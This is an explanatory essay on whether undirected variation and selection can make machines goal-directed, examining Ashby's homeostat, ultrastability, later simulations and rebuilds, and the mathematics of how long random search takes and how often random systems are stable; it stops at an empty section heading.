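# Can Undirected Variation and Selection Produce Goal-Directed Behaviour in Machines?

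## The claim and the terms it uses

Goal-directed behaviour reaches or holds an end state from many starting points and despite disturbances. A cat on a cold day settles at a comfortable distance from the fire and moves back when the fire flares up. A thermostat holds a bath at 37°C. Biologists explain the cat's ability by natural selection and learning, while the thermostat works because an engineer designed it to control temperature. Since the middle of the twentieth century, several writers have claimed that a machine can come to behave in a goal-directed way without an engineer, or anything else in or around it, aiming at that result. They argue that this can happen because the machine's parts vary without foresight and the variants that fail are eliminated.

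The claim developed in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its best-known early advocate was W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who directed research at Barnwood House in Gloucester. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) proposed a "natural selection" of behaviour patterns inside a single nervous system. Among species, the successful tend to replace the unsuccessful because the dead cannot breed. Ashby argued that within one brain or machine, stable patterns of activity similarly tend to replace unstable ones, because unstable patterns tend to destroy themselves. He refused to explain any action by the advantage it would bring later, since the origin of apparently purposeful behaviour was what he had to explain.

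Stated that simply, the claim is close to the truism that what lasts, lasts. A falsifiable version concerns a machine whose internal arrangement can change. If the changes occur regardless of whether they would help, and some process discards arrangements according to what they do while the machine keeps the rest, then within a practicable time the machine will reach or hold an end state that it could not reach or hold before. The claim fails if the machine never does so, if the changes were biased towards useful ones all along, or if somebody had already built in the arrangement that supposedly emerged.

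Even so, it comes in three strengths.

1. Selection can tune a goal-seeking mechanism that already exists. The bath has a working thermostat, but it reacts too strongly and the temperature swings. Random turns of one screw, kept whenever the swings shrink, steady it.
2. Selection can build a goal-seeking mechanism where there was none. The parts start out connected anyhow, and random reconnection eventually yields an arrangement that holds the temperature.
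3. Selection can fix what the goal is. Nobody has decided that the machine should hold temperature and not pressure, or 37°C and not 50°C, and the process itself settles the matter.

Producing the screw by selection is not evidence that selection could also produce the thermostat. And if an experimenter discards every thermostat that lets the bath go cold, he has supplied the goal himself, even if the variation in the parts was undirected.

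Ashby uses shivering to distinguish two senses of "adaptation". The first is the change by which a species that could not shiver became one that could. The second is an existing mechanism operating, as when an animal that can already shiver gets cold and starts to. All three versions of the claim concern adaptation in the first sense, where the mechanism itself changes.

### Behaviour corrected by error

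A bath with a gas heater shows how a machine can hold an end state. As the water warms, a capsule swells and moves a lever, which moves a gas tap. The tap controls the flow of gas, and so the size of the flame that heats the water. If someone pours in cold water, the capsule shrinks, the lever opens the tap and the flame grows. As the temperature rises towards the set point, the capsule swells again and the tap begins to close. If someone pours in hot water, each step runs the other way.

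The temperature acts on the flame and the flame acts on the temperature, a loop that engineers call feedback. Feedback is negative when it pushes against a deviation and positive when it makes the deviation grow. Ashby notes that if a disturbance takes a good thermostat from 37°C to 40°C, one can say in advance that the temperature will stay within limits, perhaps 36°C and 40°C. If one component is fitted backwards, the feedback becomes positive, and one cannot set a limit without considering things like the melting point of the solder.

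*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defines purpose in terms of an object's behaviour. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to wartime work by Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The paper considers only what goes into an object and what comes out, not its inner construction. It calls behaviour active when the object itself supplies the energy. Active behaviour is purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in some definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event.

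Their examples clarify "purposeful" better than their wording does. A roulette wheel is designed specifically to be purposeless. A clock is built for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but it does not move towards a final condition. A gun may be used for a purpose, but it can also be fired at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful, because reaching the target is part of how the torpedo itself behaves. So a maker's purpose is not enough to make a machine purposeful. The three did not address whether a machine could be purposeful without a maker's purpose behind it.

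They conceded that "may be interpreted" is vague, and they used feedback to make it more precise. They proposed that behaviour is teleological when it is controlled by the remaining error, which is the difference between the object's present state and the final state. "Teleology" had been discredited because it suggested a cause that comes later than its effect. A torpedo that steers by its present error needs no such cause, and it can be as deterministic as a falling stone.

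Rosenblueth and colleagues divide purposeful behaviour into kinds with and without feedback. Their example of the kind without feedback is a snake striking at a frog, too fast for any signal from the frog to alter the strike. Yet they also hold that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need negative feedback. The two statements are consistent only if a signal from the goal before the movement starts is enough to meet that requirement, as their phrase "at some time" suggests.

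They also pointed out that feedback can go wrong. A machine that follows a moving light may swing past it, receive a stronger signal to turn back, and then swing even further past it on the other side, missing by more each time. They compared it with a patient with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand shakes more and more widely as he brings a glass of water to his mouth. A loop can therefore have the right parts connected in the right order and still need tuning, and the first version of the claim is about this tuning.

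*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) gives a criterion for telling whether a machine is goal-directed or just lucky: many initial states must end in a few final ones. A car that goes once from one place to another might have had a brick on the accelerator. To show that it has a destination, one has to vary where it starts and what traffic it meets, and see that it still arrives.

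Many things pass that test, some of them very simple. Ashby counted an ordinary pendulum, which returns to the centre from either side, as an example of what people mean by goal-seeking. Philosophers have objected that no pattern of outward behaviour can establish a purpose. An advantage of the minimal sense is that people who disagree about purposes can still agree on whether a machine meets it.

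### Who arranges the parts

A thermostat is proof that a machine can correct its own errors, but it is no evidence that such a machine can arise without design, because the designer's contribution is so plain. Ashby explains that the designer of a gas heater's thermostat has to know whether warmth makes the capsule expand or shrink, which way the expansion moves the lever, which way the lever moves the tap, whether that movement raises or lowers the flow of gas, whether more gas makes a larger or a smaller flame, and how a larger flame affects the capsule. Even when five of these answers are settled, stability still depends on the sixth, because it is a property of the whole combination and not of any single part. Two stable systems can form an unstable one when joined, and two unstable systems can form a stable one.

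If a thermostat's links were arranged without regard to their effects, Ashby puts the odds that it would oppose deviations at even. The arithmetic is easy to reconstruct. Each link either passes a rise on as a rise or turns it into a fall. The loop opposes deviations only if an odd number of links turn a rise into a fall, which is true of half the possible combinations. A thermostat that worked by chance would therefore not be surprising. But a thermostat has only one loop. Four variables that all act on one another form twenty interlinked circuits, and as the number of variables grows, their effects on one another usually need more and more careful matching.

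Living bodies are full of such loops. In one of Ashby's examples, when blood glucose falls below about 0.07 per cent, the adrenal glands secrete adrenaline, the liver turns stored glycogen into glucose, and the level recovers. When glucose rises too far, insulin has the opposite effect. No engineer designed these loops, and biologists explain them by natural selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* illustrates the process with Darwin's example of wolves. Some wolves happen to have longer legs, run faster, catch more prey, and leave more offspring, which inherit the long legs. Many such rounds, each improving slightly on the last, could turn a light-sensitive patch into an eye. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced the argument to three principles, none of which requires foresight: individuals differ, the differences affect survival and reproduction, and offspring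 resemble their parents in these respects.

### Variation, selection and retention

The claim about machines needs the same three ingredients, defined without reference to organisms. Variation is change in whatever produces the behaviour. Selection is any process that keeps some variants and discards others according to what they do. (Philosophers of biology also use "natural selection" for the entire cycle, including inheritance, but here selection means only the sorting.) Retention is the preservation of a kept variant so that later changes start from it. Selection is cumulative when each round starts from what the previous round kept. The eye depends on cumulative selection, because a process that discarded its partial successes and started again each time would have to produce the entire organ at once.

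Variation is undirected, or blind, when the chance that a change occurs does not depend on whether it would help. Some changes can still be more likely than others. Suppose vibration occasionally turns the screw in the earlier thermostat example, and a worn thread makes nine turns in ten go clockwise. A clockwise turn steadies the temperature in one bath but makes the swings worse in another, which has a different heater. The variation is undirected because the odds of a clockwise turn are the same in both baths. If the screw tended to turn clockwise in the first bath and anticlockwise in the second, that would suggest the variation was directed.

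Merlin (2010), in *Evolutionary Chance Mutation*, explains that biologists mean much the same by "random" mutation. They have known for decades that mutation rates are uneven. Cytosine, one of the four bases of DNA, is chemically unstable, so stretches rich in it mutate more often, and some "hot-spots" mutate at least ten times as often as other sites. Heat can also raise the mutation rate, but the mutations it causes do not produce heat tolerance.

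Merlin turns this into a test with two conditions. To count as directed, a mutation must be more probable in an environment where it helps than in one where it does not, and, within the environment where it helps, it must be clearly more probable than useless or harmful mutations. The second condition matters in harder cases, such as some bacteria that cannot make the nutrient leucine. When starved of it, they mutate faster in the genes involved in making it. Eva Jablonka and Marion Lamb considered such mutations non-random. Merlin thinks it more plausible that the extra mutations are a by-product of starvation switching those genes on, which exposes the DNA to damage. If the damage is as likely to do nothing or make matters worse as to repair the gene, the mutations fail the second condition and are undirected, even though they are concentrated in genes where a change could help.

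Experiments can also test whether variation is undirected. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück exposed separate cultures of bacteria to a virus and counted the resistant cells in each. If contact with the virus had produced the resistance, the cultures should have held roughly similar numbers of resistant cells. If resistance had arisen by chance while the cultures were growing, a few cultures in which it arose early should have held very many resistant descendants. The counts pointed to chance mutations that occurred before the bacteria met the virus.

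None of these definitions depends on what the varying thing is made of. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) says that cybernetics as a whole studies what a thing does rather than what it is, so the material is irrelevant. Changing the material does change the practical conditions, though, and some of those changes are relevant to the claim.

A computer can copy a program exactly or with deliberate errors, and anyone can check in the code whether the errors favour useful changes, which is much easier than culturing bacteria to find out. However, a person usually writes the fitness function, the rule that scores each variant and so determines which ones the computer copies. Organisms have no such rule written for them. With a robot, the computer copies a description of the controller or the body, but the trials use a physical machine among real floors, walls and lights. They take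 time, and a variant's success depends partly on its surroundings.

A wiring pattern inside one machine is the case least like Darwin's wolves, because there is no population and there are no offspring. The machine tries one variant after another. Selection means changing the wiring again when it fails, and retention means leaving it alone when it works. Lewontin's principles concern parents and offspring, so on a strict reading this is not natural selection, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a recent reformulation that drops the requirement of reproduction. For the claim about machines, the label matters less than whether the process produces goal-directed behaviour. Ashby asked what sort of thermostat, a very simple goal-seeking device, could be assembled at random and then rearrange its own parts until it held a temperature. His answer was the homeostat, a machine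 that changed its wiring at random until it became stable.

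## Ashby's homeostat: random rewiring until stable

The homeostat, which Ashby built in 1948, consists of four identical electrical units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The machine's main variables are the angles of the four magnets from their central positions. The central position stands for the proper value of some quantity such as temperature or blood glucose, and the machine counts as stable if all four magnets return to the centre after a push.

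Each magnet carries a wire that dips into a trough of water with an electrode at each end. The voltage varies along the trough, so the wire's voltage depends on the magnet's position. A valve converts this voltage into an output current roughly proportional to the magnet's distance from centre, and the current's direction depends on which side the magnet is on. The unit sends this current to a coil at each of the four magnets, including its own. Each magnet therefore has four coils acting on it and turns according to the sum of their currents.

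Each of the sixteen connections has two controls. A commutator sets the direction in which the current enters the coil, which determines whether a swing to the right in one unit pushes another to the right or left. A potentiometer sets how much of the current gets through. If the operator sets all thirty-two controls by hand, the homeostat is an ordinary machine that is either stable or unstable. With some settings, the magnets move to the centre and resist displacement. With others, a small movement of one magnet moves the rest, which push it further, and all of them swing away from the centre faster and faster.

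The operator can also route the connections through uniselectors, which are stepping switches with 25 positions. Each position puts different components into the circuit, which changes the sign and strength of the connections. Ashby took the values from a published table of random numbers. Four uniselectors, one per unit, give 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations.

Each unit has a relay that closes only when the magnet has swung about 45 degrees from the centre, because the output current is too weak to close it before then. While the relay is closed, the uniselector advances one position every two or three seconds. When the magnet comes back, the relay opens and the uniselector stops.

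The variation in the wiring is undirected. The wiring changes only when a magnet has swung too far, but the next wiring does not depend on which wiring would help, because the switches step through their positions in the same order whatever has gone wrong. Once built, the machine need not contain any randomness. Someone who knew the list of components and the positions of the magnets and switches could compute the entire run in advance.

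### Why unstable wirings disappear

Ashby uses the idea of a field to explain why this process tends to end in stability. For two magnets, each point on a sheet of paper can stand for one pair of positions, and the machine will move from each point along some line. The field is the whole pattern of these lines under one setting of the wiring, so changing the wiring replaces the whole field. In a stable field the lines run to a resting point, while in an unstable one they run off towards the edges.

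He also defines step-functions, which are quantities that stay constant, jump, and then stay constant at a new value. The electrical resistance of a fuse is one, since it stays low until the fuse blows and is very high afterwards. The states that make a step-function jump are called its critical states. For the fuse, these are currents large enough to blow it. In the homeostat, the connection values on the uniselectors are step-functions, and their critical states are the magnet positions beyond about 45 degrees. On the sheet of paper, these positions surround a square with the resting position at its centre.

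Ashby follows an imaginary run through four fields. The first carries the machine from a point inside the square to the edge, where a step-function jumps and changes the field. The second also leads outwards from there, so another jump replaces it. The third has a resting point inside the square that the machine could have reached from many other positions, but the line from its present position leads out, and this field is replaced too. The fourth leads inwards, and the machine comes to rest, meets no more critical states and makes no more changes. Ashby calls a field that ends the process terminal, and a system that works this way ultrastable.

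An unstable field brings about its own replacement by carrying the magnets to the relays, while a stable field persists because it keeps them away. Nothing in the machine describes a stable wiring, compares two wirings or measures how good the present one is. The biologist Herbert Jennings had seen something similar in *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal. Under a stream of irritating particles, it bent aside, then reversed the beating of its cilia, then contracted into its tube, and finally left the tube and swam away. Ashby credits Jennings with grasping that aimless change can lead to adaptation if some active process rejects the bad results. Jennings had given no physical reason for this rejection, but in the homeostat it happens because instability moves the magnets to the relays.

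The process can discard a wiring that was good from most starting points, as the third field in the example shows. It can also keep a poor one, such as a field in which the machine's current line stays inside the square while nearly all the others lead out. Such a field is terminal until something nudges the machine onto another line. Ashby argued that small random knocks, which are unavoidable in practice, weed these fields out. Fields with a resting point near the centre survive most knocks, unlike those with one near the edge, so they come to predominate over time. Disturbance is therefore part of the selection, because a machine that was never disturbed could keep a wiring that was stable only until the first push, and so would fail the test for goal-directed behaviour.

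### One magnet, then two

The smallest homeostat is a single unit connected to itself. Let x be the swing of its magnet in radians. If there is enough friction, the motion follows

dx/dt = ax

where a is the value that the uniselector supplies. A magnet that starts at x₀ is at x₀e^(at) after time t. Suppose it starts at 0.2. If a is −0.5, the swing shrinks to 0.07 after two units of time and goes on shrinking. If a is +0.5, the swing grows to 0.54 after two units and reaches the limit of π/4, or 45 degrees, after about 2.7. The uniselector then supplies a new value of a.

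If positive and negative values are equally likely, each setting has an even chance of being stable and ending the search. Ashby shows that when each new field is stable with independent probability p, the average number of fields, including the final one, is 1/p, which here is two. Only one run in sixteen would need more than four fields.

When x is exactly zero, dx/dt is also zero, whatever the value of a. Even under a bad wiring, a magnet balanced at the centre stays there until something moves it.

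When *a* is negative, the feedback is negative. The single unit can start with a connection that makes every error grow and end with one that corrects errors, without anyone choosing the sign. This is an instance of the second version of the claim, in which selection builds a goal-seeking mechanism where there was none. It is also about the easiest instance possible, since a coin toss would work as well as the table of random numbers.

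Two units have to match each other. Suppose that each magnet, left alone, returns to the centre at a rate j, that unit 2 acts on unit 1 with strength a, and that unit 1 acts on unit 2 with strength b:

dx₁/dt = −jx₁ + ax₂

dx₂/dt = bx₁ − jx₂

The pair is stable when ab is less than j². If a and b have opposite signs, ab is negative and the condition always holds. If they have the same sign and are strong enough, a swing in one magnet comes back to it amplified, and both magnets' swings keep growing. With j = 0.5, setting a to +0.8 makes the pair stable if b is −0.8 but unstable if b is +0.8. So nobody could fill the uniselector with correct values for a without knowing b.

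### The records

Ashby published tracings of the magnets' movements. In one, a single unit fed its output back to itself through a uniselector. He pushed the magnet aside and it returned. He then reversed the polarity of the connection, which made the feedback positive. The magnet ran past its limit, the uniselector moved one step, and the first new value happened to be stable. When he reversed the polarity again, that value was no longer stable. The next three positions failed and the fourth worked. If each position has an even chance of being stable, three or more failures in a row happen one time in eight, so both results are about what chance would produce.

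With two units, Ashby set the connection from unit 1 to unit 2 by hand and left the return connection to a uniselector. Reversing the hand-set connection made the pair unstable, and the uniselector restored stability on the first trial. An upward movement of magnet 2, which had pushed magnet 1 up before the reversal, now pushed it down. Random switching had reversed the return connection, which compensated for the reversal of the hand-set one, as the condition on ab requires when both connections are strong. After a second reversal, the uniselector restored stability on the third trial.

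Ashby thought of his glass-fibre test only after the machine was finished, so it answers the objection that he had planned for the disturbance, as he might have for reversed polarity, better than his other tests do. While three units were running stably, he joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they could move only together. This made the system unstable. The uniselectors stepped until they reached a combination that was stable with the fibre in place, and the magnets again returned after a push. When he gently lifted the fibre away, the system became unstable again, because the new wiring relied on it. Ashby takes this to be a general property of ultrastable systems, which settle on values that are stable under whatever conditions happen to hold, usual or not. He could not have built in a response to a fibre he had not thought of, but he had built in a large stock of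 arrangements, some of which turned out to suit it.

In another test, Ashby kept reversing one commutator to imitate an animal that alternates between two environments. The machine lost its first wiring, which suited only one polarity, but kept the next, which happened to suit both.

Ashby also trained the machine. He pushed magnet 1 and watched magnet 2. If magnet 2 moved the same way, he forced magnet 3 past its limit, which triggered a change in the wiring. After two of these "punishments", magnet 2 moved the opposite way, and it did so again in both later tests. The rewiring was still random, but this time Ashby had a particular response in mind and decided what counted as failure.

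Ashby uses an automatic pilot to explain the practical difference between stable and ultrastable machines. Properly connected to the ailerons, it corrects every roll of the aeroplane. If a mechanic connects it the wrong way round, it makes a small roll larger and keeps doing so. A homeostat in its place would also make the roll worse at first, but when the roll reached the limit, its connections would start to change. The first suitable connection would bring the aeroplane level and keep it there. This was a thought experiment, and Ashby admitted that the homeostat was not well suited to the job. The example also assumes that the aeroplane can survive a roll to the limit, perhaps several times, with two or three seconds for each wrong connection.

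### What still has to be specified

An ordinary linear system with a thousand variables needs at least a thousand correct adjustments to make it stable. An ultrastable one, Ashby says, needs about six items of specification. He lists them as things that an animal's genes would have to provide:

1. The animal and its environment must together form a state-determined system, one whose present state fixes what it does next.
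2. The system must be actively dynamic.
3. The essential variables must be defined for the species.
4. There must be step-functions.
5. The critical states of the step-functions must all be similar.
6. The critical states must be related to the limits of the essential variables, so that the wiring changes before a variable reaches a fatal value.

None of the six items specifies which wiring is right, which is the core of Ashby's claim. But they are still a substantial contribution from the designer. Ashby supplied all six in the homeostat, and through the third and sixth he decided that the magnets should stay near the centre. Each item is also a kind of thing to supply, and a larger machine may need more of the same kind. A fifth unit, for example, would need no new rule, but it would need its own relay with the limit set correctly. Ashby thought natural selection could have assembled the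 six gradually in animals.

The list leaves out at least the delay between trials. Two chapters later, Ashby acknowledges that he has not yet discussed it and that it is an essential part of the method. If the switch moves too soon, the machine discards a good wiring before it can bring the magnets back, while waiting too long gives a bad wiring time to do serious damage. A separate device supplied the delay of two or three seconds, which suited the homeostat's magnets.

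### Where it fails

An ultrastable system reacts only when something crosses its critical states. If these have the wrong relation to the essential variables, the system may pursue an inappropriate goal or do nothing while it is in danger. Ashby compares such a system to a girl of seven who could not feel pain. She had crawled over rocks until she had worn the skin off her hands and knees, and more than once her mother smelt burning flesh and found her leaning against the hot stove. Most animals are similarly defenceless against a poison that has no taste or smell.

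This kind of trial and error works only if the machine can survive its errors, so sudden dangers defeat it even when the limits are well placed. In all the successful demonstrations the effects were continuous, so a magnet approached its limit gradually. Ashby imagines connecting the homeostat to a relay that does nothing until the magnets pass through one particular state, and then releases a powerful spring that drags them away from the centre. The homeostat would take no step to avoid that state. A stalking cat exploits the same weakness in its prey by keeping the scene peaceful until the last moment.

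Ashby counts these failures, and those due to a wrong delay, in the homeostat's favour, because he aimed to copy the living brain and a good copy should fail where the brain fails. This is a reasonable defence of his model of the brain. It gives less support to the claim about machines, which still have these weaknesses even if animals share them.

Ashby names two other faults that he does not excuse, since animals are largely free of them. First, the homeostat cannot partly succeed. In the record with four trials, the first three achieved nothing and the fourth achieved everything, whereas a puppy gets steadier on its legs from day to day. Second, the homeostat does not keep earlier adaptations. If it adapts to one environment, then to another, and then returns to the first, it has to start again and will be no quicker the second time. By contrast, a child who learns what two times three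 is still remembers two times two.

Both faults come from what the homeostat retains. It keeps one wiring for as long as that wiring works and nothing from the wirings that failed, even those that nearly worked. No trial builds on the one before, so selection is not cumulative. Ashby pointed out that small, separate ultrastable systems would do better on both counts, because each could find its own terminal field and hold it while the others were still searching. He thought the most serious difficulty was another one, the steep growth of search time with the number of connected variables.

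### Simulations and rebuilds

Capehart (1967), in *Digital Simulation of the Homeostat Modified to Show Memory and Learning*, simulated the homeostat on an IBM computer, with up to ten variables and random whole-number connection strengths between −9 and +9. He repeated the alternating-environment test and the trainer test. With four variables, six of ten runs adapted to the alternation, after about six rewirings on average, and six of nine adapted to the training, after about three. Larger versions did worse, and none of the nine training runs with ten variables succeeded.

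In all these four-variable runs, Capehart had made every unit's self-feedback negative, so that each unit would return to its centre on its own. When he gave the self-feedback random signs instead, only one of nine runs adapted to the alternation, and none of nine adapted to the training. This was partly because, when a variable passed its limit, his program drew new values for the connections from the other units but left the unit's own self-feedback unchanged. Such a linear system can be stable only if its self-feedback terms add up to less than zero. With random signs, the total is positive in roughly half of all cases, and rewiring the other connections then cannot make the system stable.

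The point holds for small systems too. Two units with entirely random connections have a one in four chance of being stable, but three in four if both have negative self-feedback. Capehart justified the negative signs by saying that negative feedback is the basic principle of any error-controlled system. That is true, but random rewiring was supposed to find the negative feedback itself. In his successful runs, blind change coordinated parts that already corrected their own errors, which is more than adjusting one setting on a working thermostat but much less than building one.

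Capehart then gave the homeostat a memory. The program stored each successful set of connections and tried the stored sets before making random changes. Starting with an empty memory, it met twenty inputs, adapted to three by trial and error and to thirteen from memory, and failed on four. Starting with fifteen stable sets in memory, it adapted to eighteen from memory and one by trial and error, and failed on one. Capehart then had the program try the most often successful sets first, which reduced the average search from 2.15 stored sets to 1.65 over 34 inputs. He reported that other runs showed a marginal improvement or none. The memory removes the fault that Ashby had admitted, but it relies on a filing system that Capehart designed, including four classes of input that he defined by hand.

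In *The Daisystat*, Dyke simulated a four-unit homeostat and then replaced its switches with a population. In the plain simulation, a push to one unit drove all four out of range, and random changes continued until the system reached a new stable state. The Daisystat has four environmental resources and a hundred kinds of individual. Each kind has a preferred level of every resource and an effect on every resource, all drawn at random. Kinds whose preferred levels are close to the current ones become more abundant, which increases their effects on the environment. When Dyke suddenly raised one resource by five units on a scale of a hundred, all four resources shifted, and the population kept changing until the resources settled at new levels.

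Selection in this model favours individuals that thrive in the present conditions, regardless of how they affect those conditions, yet regulation still appears. Dyke also did not prescribe the levels at which the resources settle, whereas Ashby had fixed the limits on his magnets. This gives some support to the third version of the claim, that the process itself determines the goal. The support is limited because every individual begins with a preferred level, and the process only determines which preferences prevail.

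Ashby had also suggested a mobile homeostat with its critical states set so that it would seek bright places. Battle (2014), in *Ashby’s mobile homeostat*, simulated this and found that the robot reached equilibrium sooner with fewer units and fewer internal connections. He then built a real one. *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* describes it in detail. It has two homeostat units, each driving one motor, and four photocells that respond to a single lamp. Every three seconds the robot checks whether the light has become too weak or a motor has stuck at its maximum. If so, it draws new random weights. A set of weights counts as stable once it has lasted for twenty checks, or one minute.

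The robot found many stable settings, and many of them made it spin on the spot. The rule requires only that the light not fall below a minimum, so a robot that starts in adequate light can satisfy it by spinning, which keeps the light level constant. Battle was more interested in a setting that made the robot drive backwards and anticlockwise around the lamp, circling it about once every 6.7 seconds, with the light always above the minimum.

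Random change played a smaller role here than in the original machine. Battle had fixed six of the circling robot's ten weights, including negative self-feedback for both units. He had also combined the photocell signals so that the robot received its bearing to the lamp separately from the brightness. Whenever the robot strayed too far, another routine returned it to a set distance and orientation. A minute's survival shows that the circling could keep the light within limits, but not that it would do so from many different starting positions. Battle's calculation suggests that it might not. For these weights, with both motors in reverse, he found a steady solution with the lamp on the robot's right but none with the lamp on its left.

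## How long random search takes

An ultrastable machine keeps a stable wiring once it has found one, but the principle sets no limit on how long the search may take. Ashby admitted that "success at the millionth trial is equivalent to failure". At one trial every two or three seconds, a million trials would take the homeostat between three and five weeks. An animal that took that long to correct a severe fall in its blood glucose would die.

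The machine is likely to run out of time before it runs out of wirings to try. Ten switches with two positions each give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give over a million. Ashby calculates that a man who tried ten wirings a second, day and night for seventy years, would need only thirty-five such switches to avoid repeating one.

Ashby's first numerical example is an animal that must cope with several environments using a single wiring. Suppose that any wiring has one chance in ten of being stable in any given environment, and that these chances are independent. A wiring then has one chance in a hundred of suiting two environments, and one in 10^N of suiting N. If the search takes one second on average for a single environment, which means ten trials a second, then for N environments it takes

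t = (1/10) × 10^N seconds.

Random search takes 100 seconds for three environments and 10^19 seconds for twenty. That is about 3.2 billion centuries, more than twenty times the age of the universe. A machine that worked a million times faster would still need over 300,000 years.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the environments are independent. If they resemble each other, a wiring that suits one will probably suit the next, and the search is shorter. If they make conflicting demands, the search may be longer or even hopeless. But Ashby thought that other plausible numbers would lead to the same conclusion, and that brains cannot work this way. If people had to wait for one wiring to give them all their adult abilities at once, they would wait for ever, yet nearly every infant acquires those abilities within twenty years.

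### All at once, in succession or independently

To find out what was missing, Ashby compared three ways in which N variables could all become stable. In all three, each variable has the same chance p of becoming stable in any one second, regardless of the others.

If all N variables must succeed in the same second, the chance of this in any given second is p^N, so the average wait is 1/p^N seconds. If each variable starts only when the one before it has settled, each takes 1/p seconds on average, and the average total is N/p. If they all search at the same time and each one stops when it succeeds, Ashby says that the wait is difficult to specify but will be of the order of 1/p, the average for a single variable.

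He then works out the three times for a thousand variables, each with an even chance of success per second.

| How the variables succeed | Ashby's formula | Ashby's printed value | Recalculated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the same second | 1/p^N | 3 × 10^291 centuries | 3 × 10^291 centuries |
| In succession | N/p | about 8 minutes | about 33 minutes |
| Independently | of the order of 1/p | about half a second | about 11 seconds |

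The second and third printed values do not follow from the formulas. Dividing 1,000 by one half gives 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes. Ashby seems to have multiplied by one half instead, which gives 500 seconds, or about 8 minutes. The same mistake would give half a second instead of two seconds in the third case.

Even two seconds is too short for the third case, because it is the average wait for one variable, and the system has to wait for the slowest of a thousand. About half of the unsettled variables settle each second, so about 500 are left after one second, 250 after two, and only one after ten. The last one settles after just over 11 seconds on average, and doubling the number of variables adds only about one second. Ashby's argument still holds after these corrections, because a search of 33 minutes is practical, unlike one of 10^291 centuries.

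The variation is equally blind in all three cases, and the chance p is the same. The search times differ because of what the machine retains. In the first case, it redraws all thousand variables even if only one is wrong. In the other two, it keeps each variable that comes out right and goes on searching for the rest, so selection is cumulative.

In Ashby's everyday example, someone watches passing cars for number plates ending in 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, in that order. If the ten cars must pass consecutively, about 10,000,000,000 cars will go by first. If the watcher may wait for a 0, then for a 1, and so on, Ashby says about fifty cars will be enough. His own formula gives a hundred, since each digit takes ten cars on average, but again the correction hardly matters compared with 10,000,000,000.

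He also mentions crystals. Once a crystal has started to grow, a single molecule that happens to arrive in the right position can join it, whatever the others in the solution are doing. Even the smallest visible crystal contains billions of molecules, and it would never form if they all had to drift into position at the same moment.

### How often a random system is stable

The formula 1/p^N assumes that each variable has a separate chance of success. In a homeostat, stability depends on the whole set of connections, so we have to find directly how often a randomly connected system is stable.

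With two variables, the answer follows from a short argument. Let the system be

dx₁/dt = ax₁ + bx₂

dx₂/dt = cx₁ + dx₂

where a and d are the effects of the variables on themselves, and b and c are their effects on each other. The system returns to rest after any small push if a + d is negative and ad is greater than bc. Suppose that all four numbers come from the same distribution, with positive and negative values equally likely, and ignore exact ties. Then ad is as likely to be greater than bc as to be less, so half of all systems meet the second condition. Reversing all four signs leaves ad and bc unchanged but reverses the sign of a + d. Half of the systems that meet the second condition therefore meet the first as well, and the chance of stability is 1/4.

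If each variable is stable on its own, a and d are both negative, so the first condition always holds and ad is positive. Half the time, b and c have opposite signs, which makes bc negative and the system stable. In the other half, bc is positive and equally likely to be smaller or larger than ad, and the system is stable when it is smaller. The chance of stability is therefore 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

For larger systems, Ashby had no formula, and he believed that the problem was unsolved even for simple distributions, so he tested random samples. He filled square matrices with whole numbers between −9 and +9 from a published table of random numbers. Each number stood for the effect of one variable on another or on itself. He then checked each matrix with Adolf Hurwitz's rule, which determines whether a linear system is stable without tracing its behaviour over time. The work grew roughly as the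 fifth power of the number of variables, so doubling that number made each check take about thirty-two times as long. He admitted that his results proved little, but they suggested that large random systems are seldom stable. He advised assuming that a large system is unstable until there is evidence that it is stable.

These tests can show only a limited amount about brains because they cover only linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes. Ashby did not claim that the nervous system is linear, but he proved that a large class of systems behaves almost linearly close to a resting point. The tests therefore help show whether such systems can recover from small pushes.

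Later work supported his suspicion. Weintraub and Makridakis (1971), in *On the synthesis of general systems*, found that the probability of stability in linear systems falls exponentially as the number of variables grows. This made the search longer in Capehart's simulated homeostat. To adapt to an alternating environment, it needed on average 1.2 rewirings with two variables, 6.2 with four and 20.3 with seven. The real increase was probably steeper, because these averages include only the runs that adapted, nine out of ten with two variables but only two out of five with seven. Capehart also gave the larger systems, but not the two-variable ones, the advantage of negative self-feedback. The nine failed training runs with ten variables took over seventeen hours of computer time.

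Ashby returned to the question in 1970 with M. R. Gardner. They simulated systems of four, seven and ten variables, with each variable stable on its own, and varied the connectance, the proportion of possible connections that are present. Their results suggested that a large system stays stable as connectance increases to a critical level, then suddenly becomes unstable.

In 1972 the theoretical ecologist Robert May worked out where this happens when the number of variables n is large. In his model, each variable left alone returns to rest at a rate of 1. Each connection is present with probability C, and its strength is random, with an average of zero and a typical size of α (strictly, the square root of the average squared strength). The system is almost certainly stable if

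α√(nC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is greater than 1.

Roughly, the formula compares the pushes on one variable with that variable's own tendency to return to rest. The variable receives about nC pushes, each of typical size α. Their signs are random, so they partly cancel, and their combined size grows only as the square root of their number. The tendency to return to rest has a strength of 1 and must outweigh this combined push. If α is 0.1 and every variable acts on every other, the limit is about a hundred variables. If only one connection in ten is present, the limit is about a thousand. May's mathematics applies to large systems, but he found that it agreed with Gardner and Ashby's simulations to within 30 per cent even for four variables.

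Blind rewiring is useful only in a narrow band around May's threshold, and the band gets narrower as the system grows. Well below the threshold, almost any random wiring of a large system is stable, so no search is needed, while well above it almost none is, and a random search would take impracticably long.

The formula does not rule out large, richly connected systems that are stable. Real food webs and power grids withstand constant disturbance, and May took this to mean that their connections have some structure that random connections lack.

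### Partly independent subsystems

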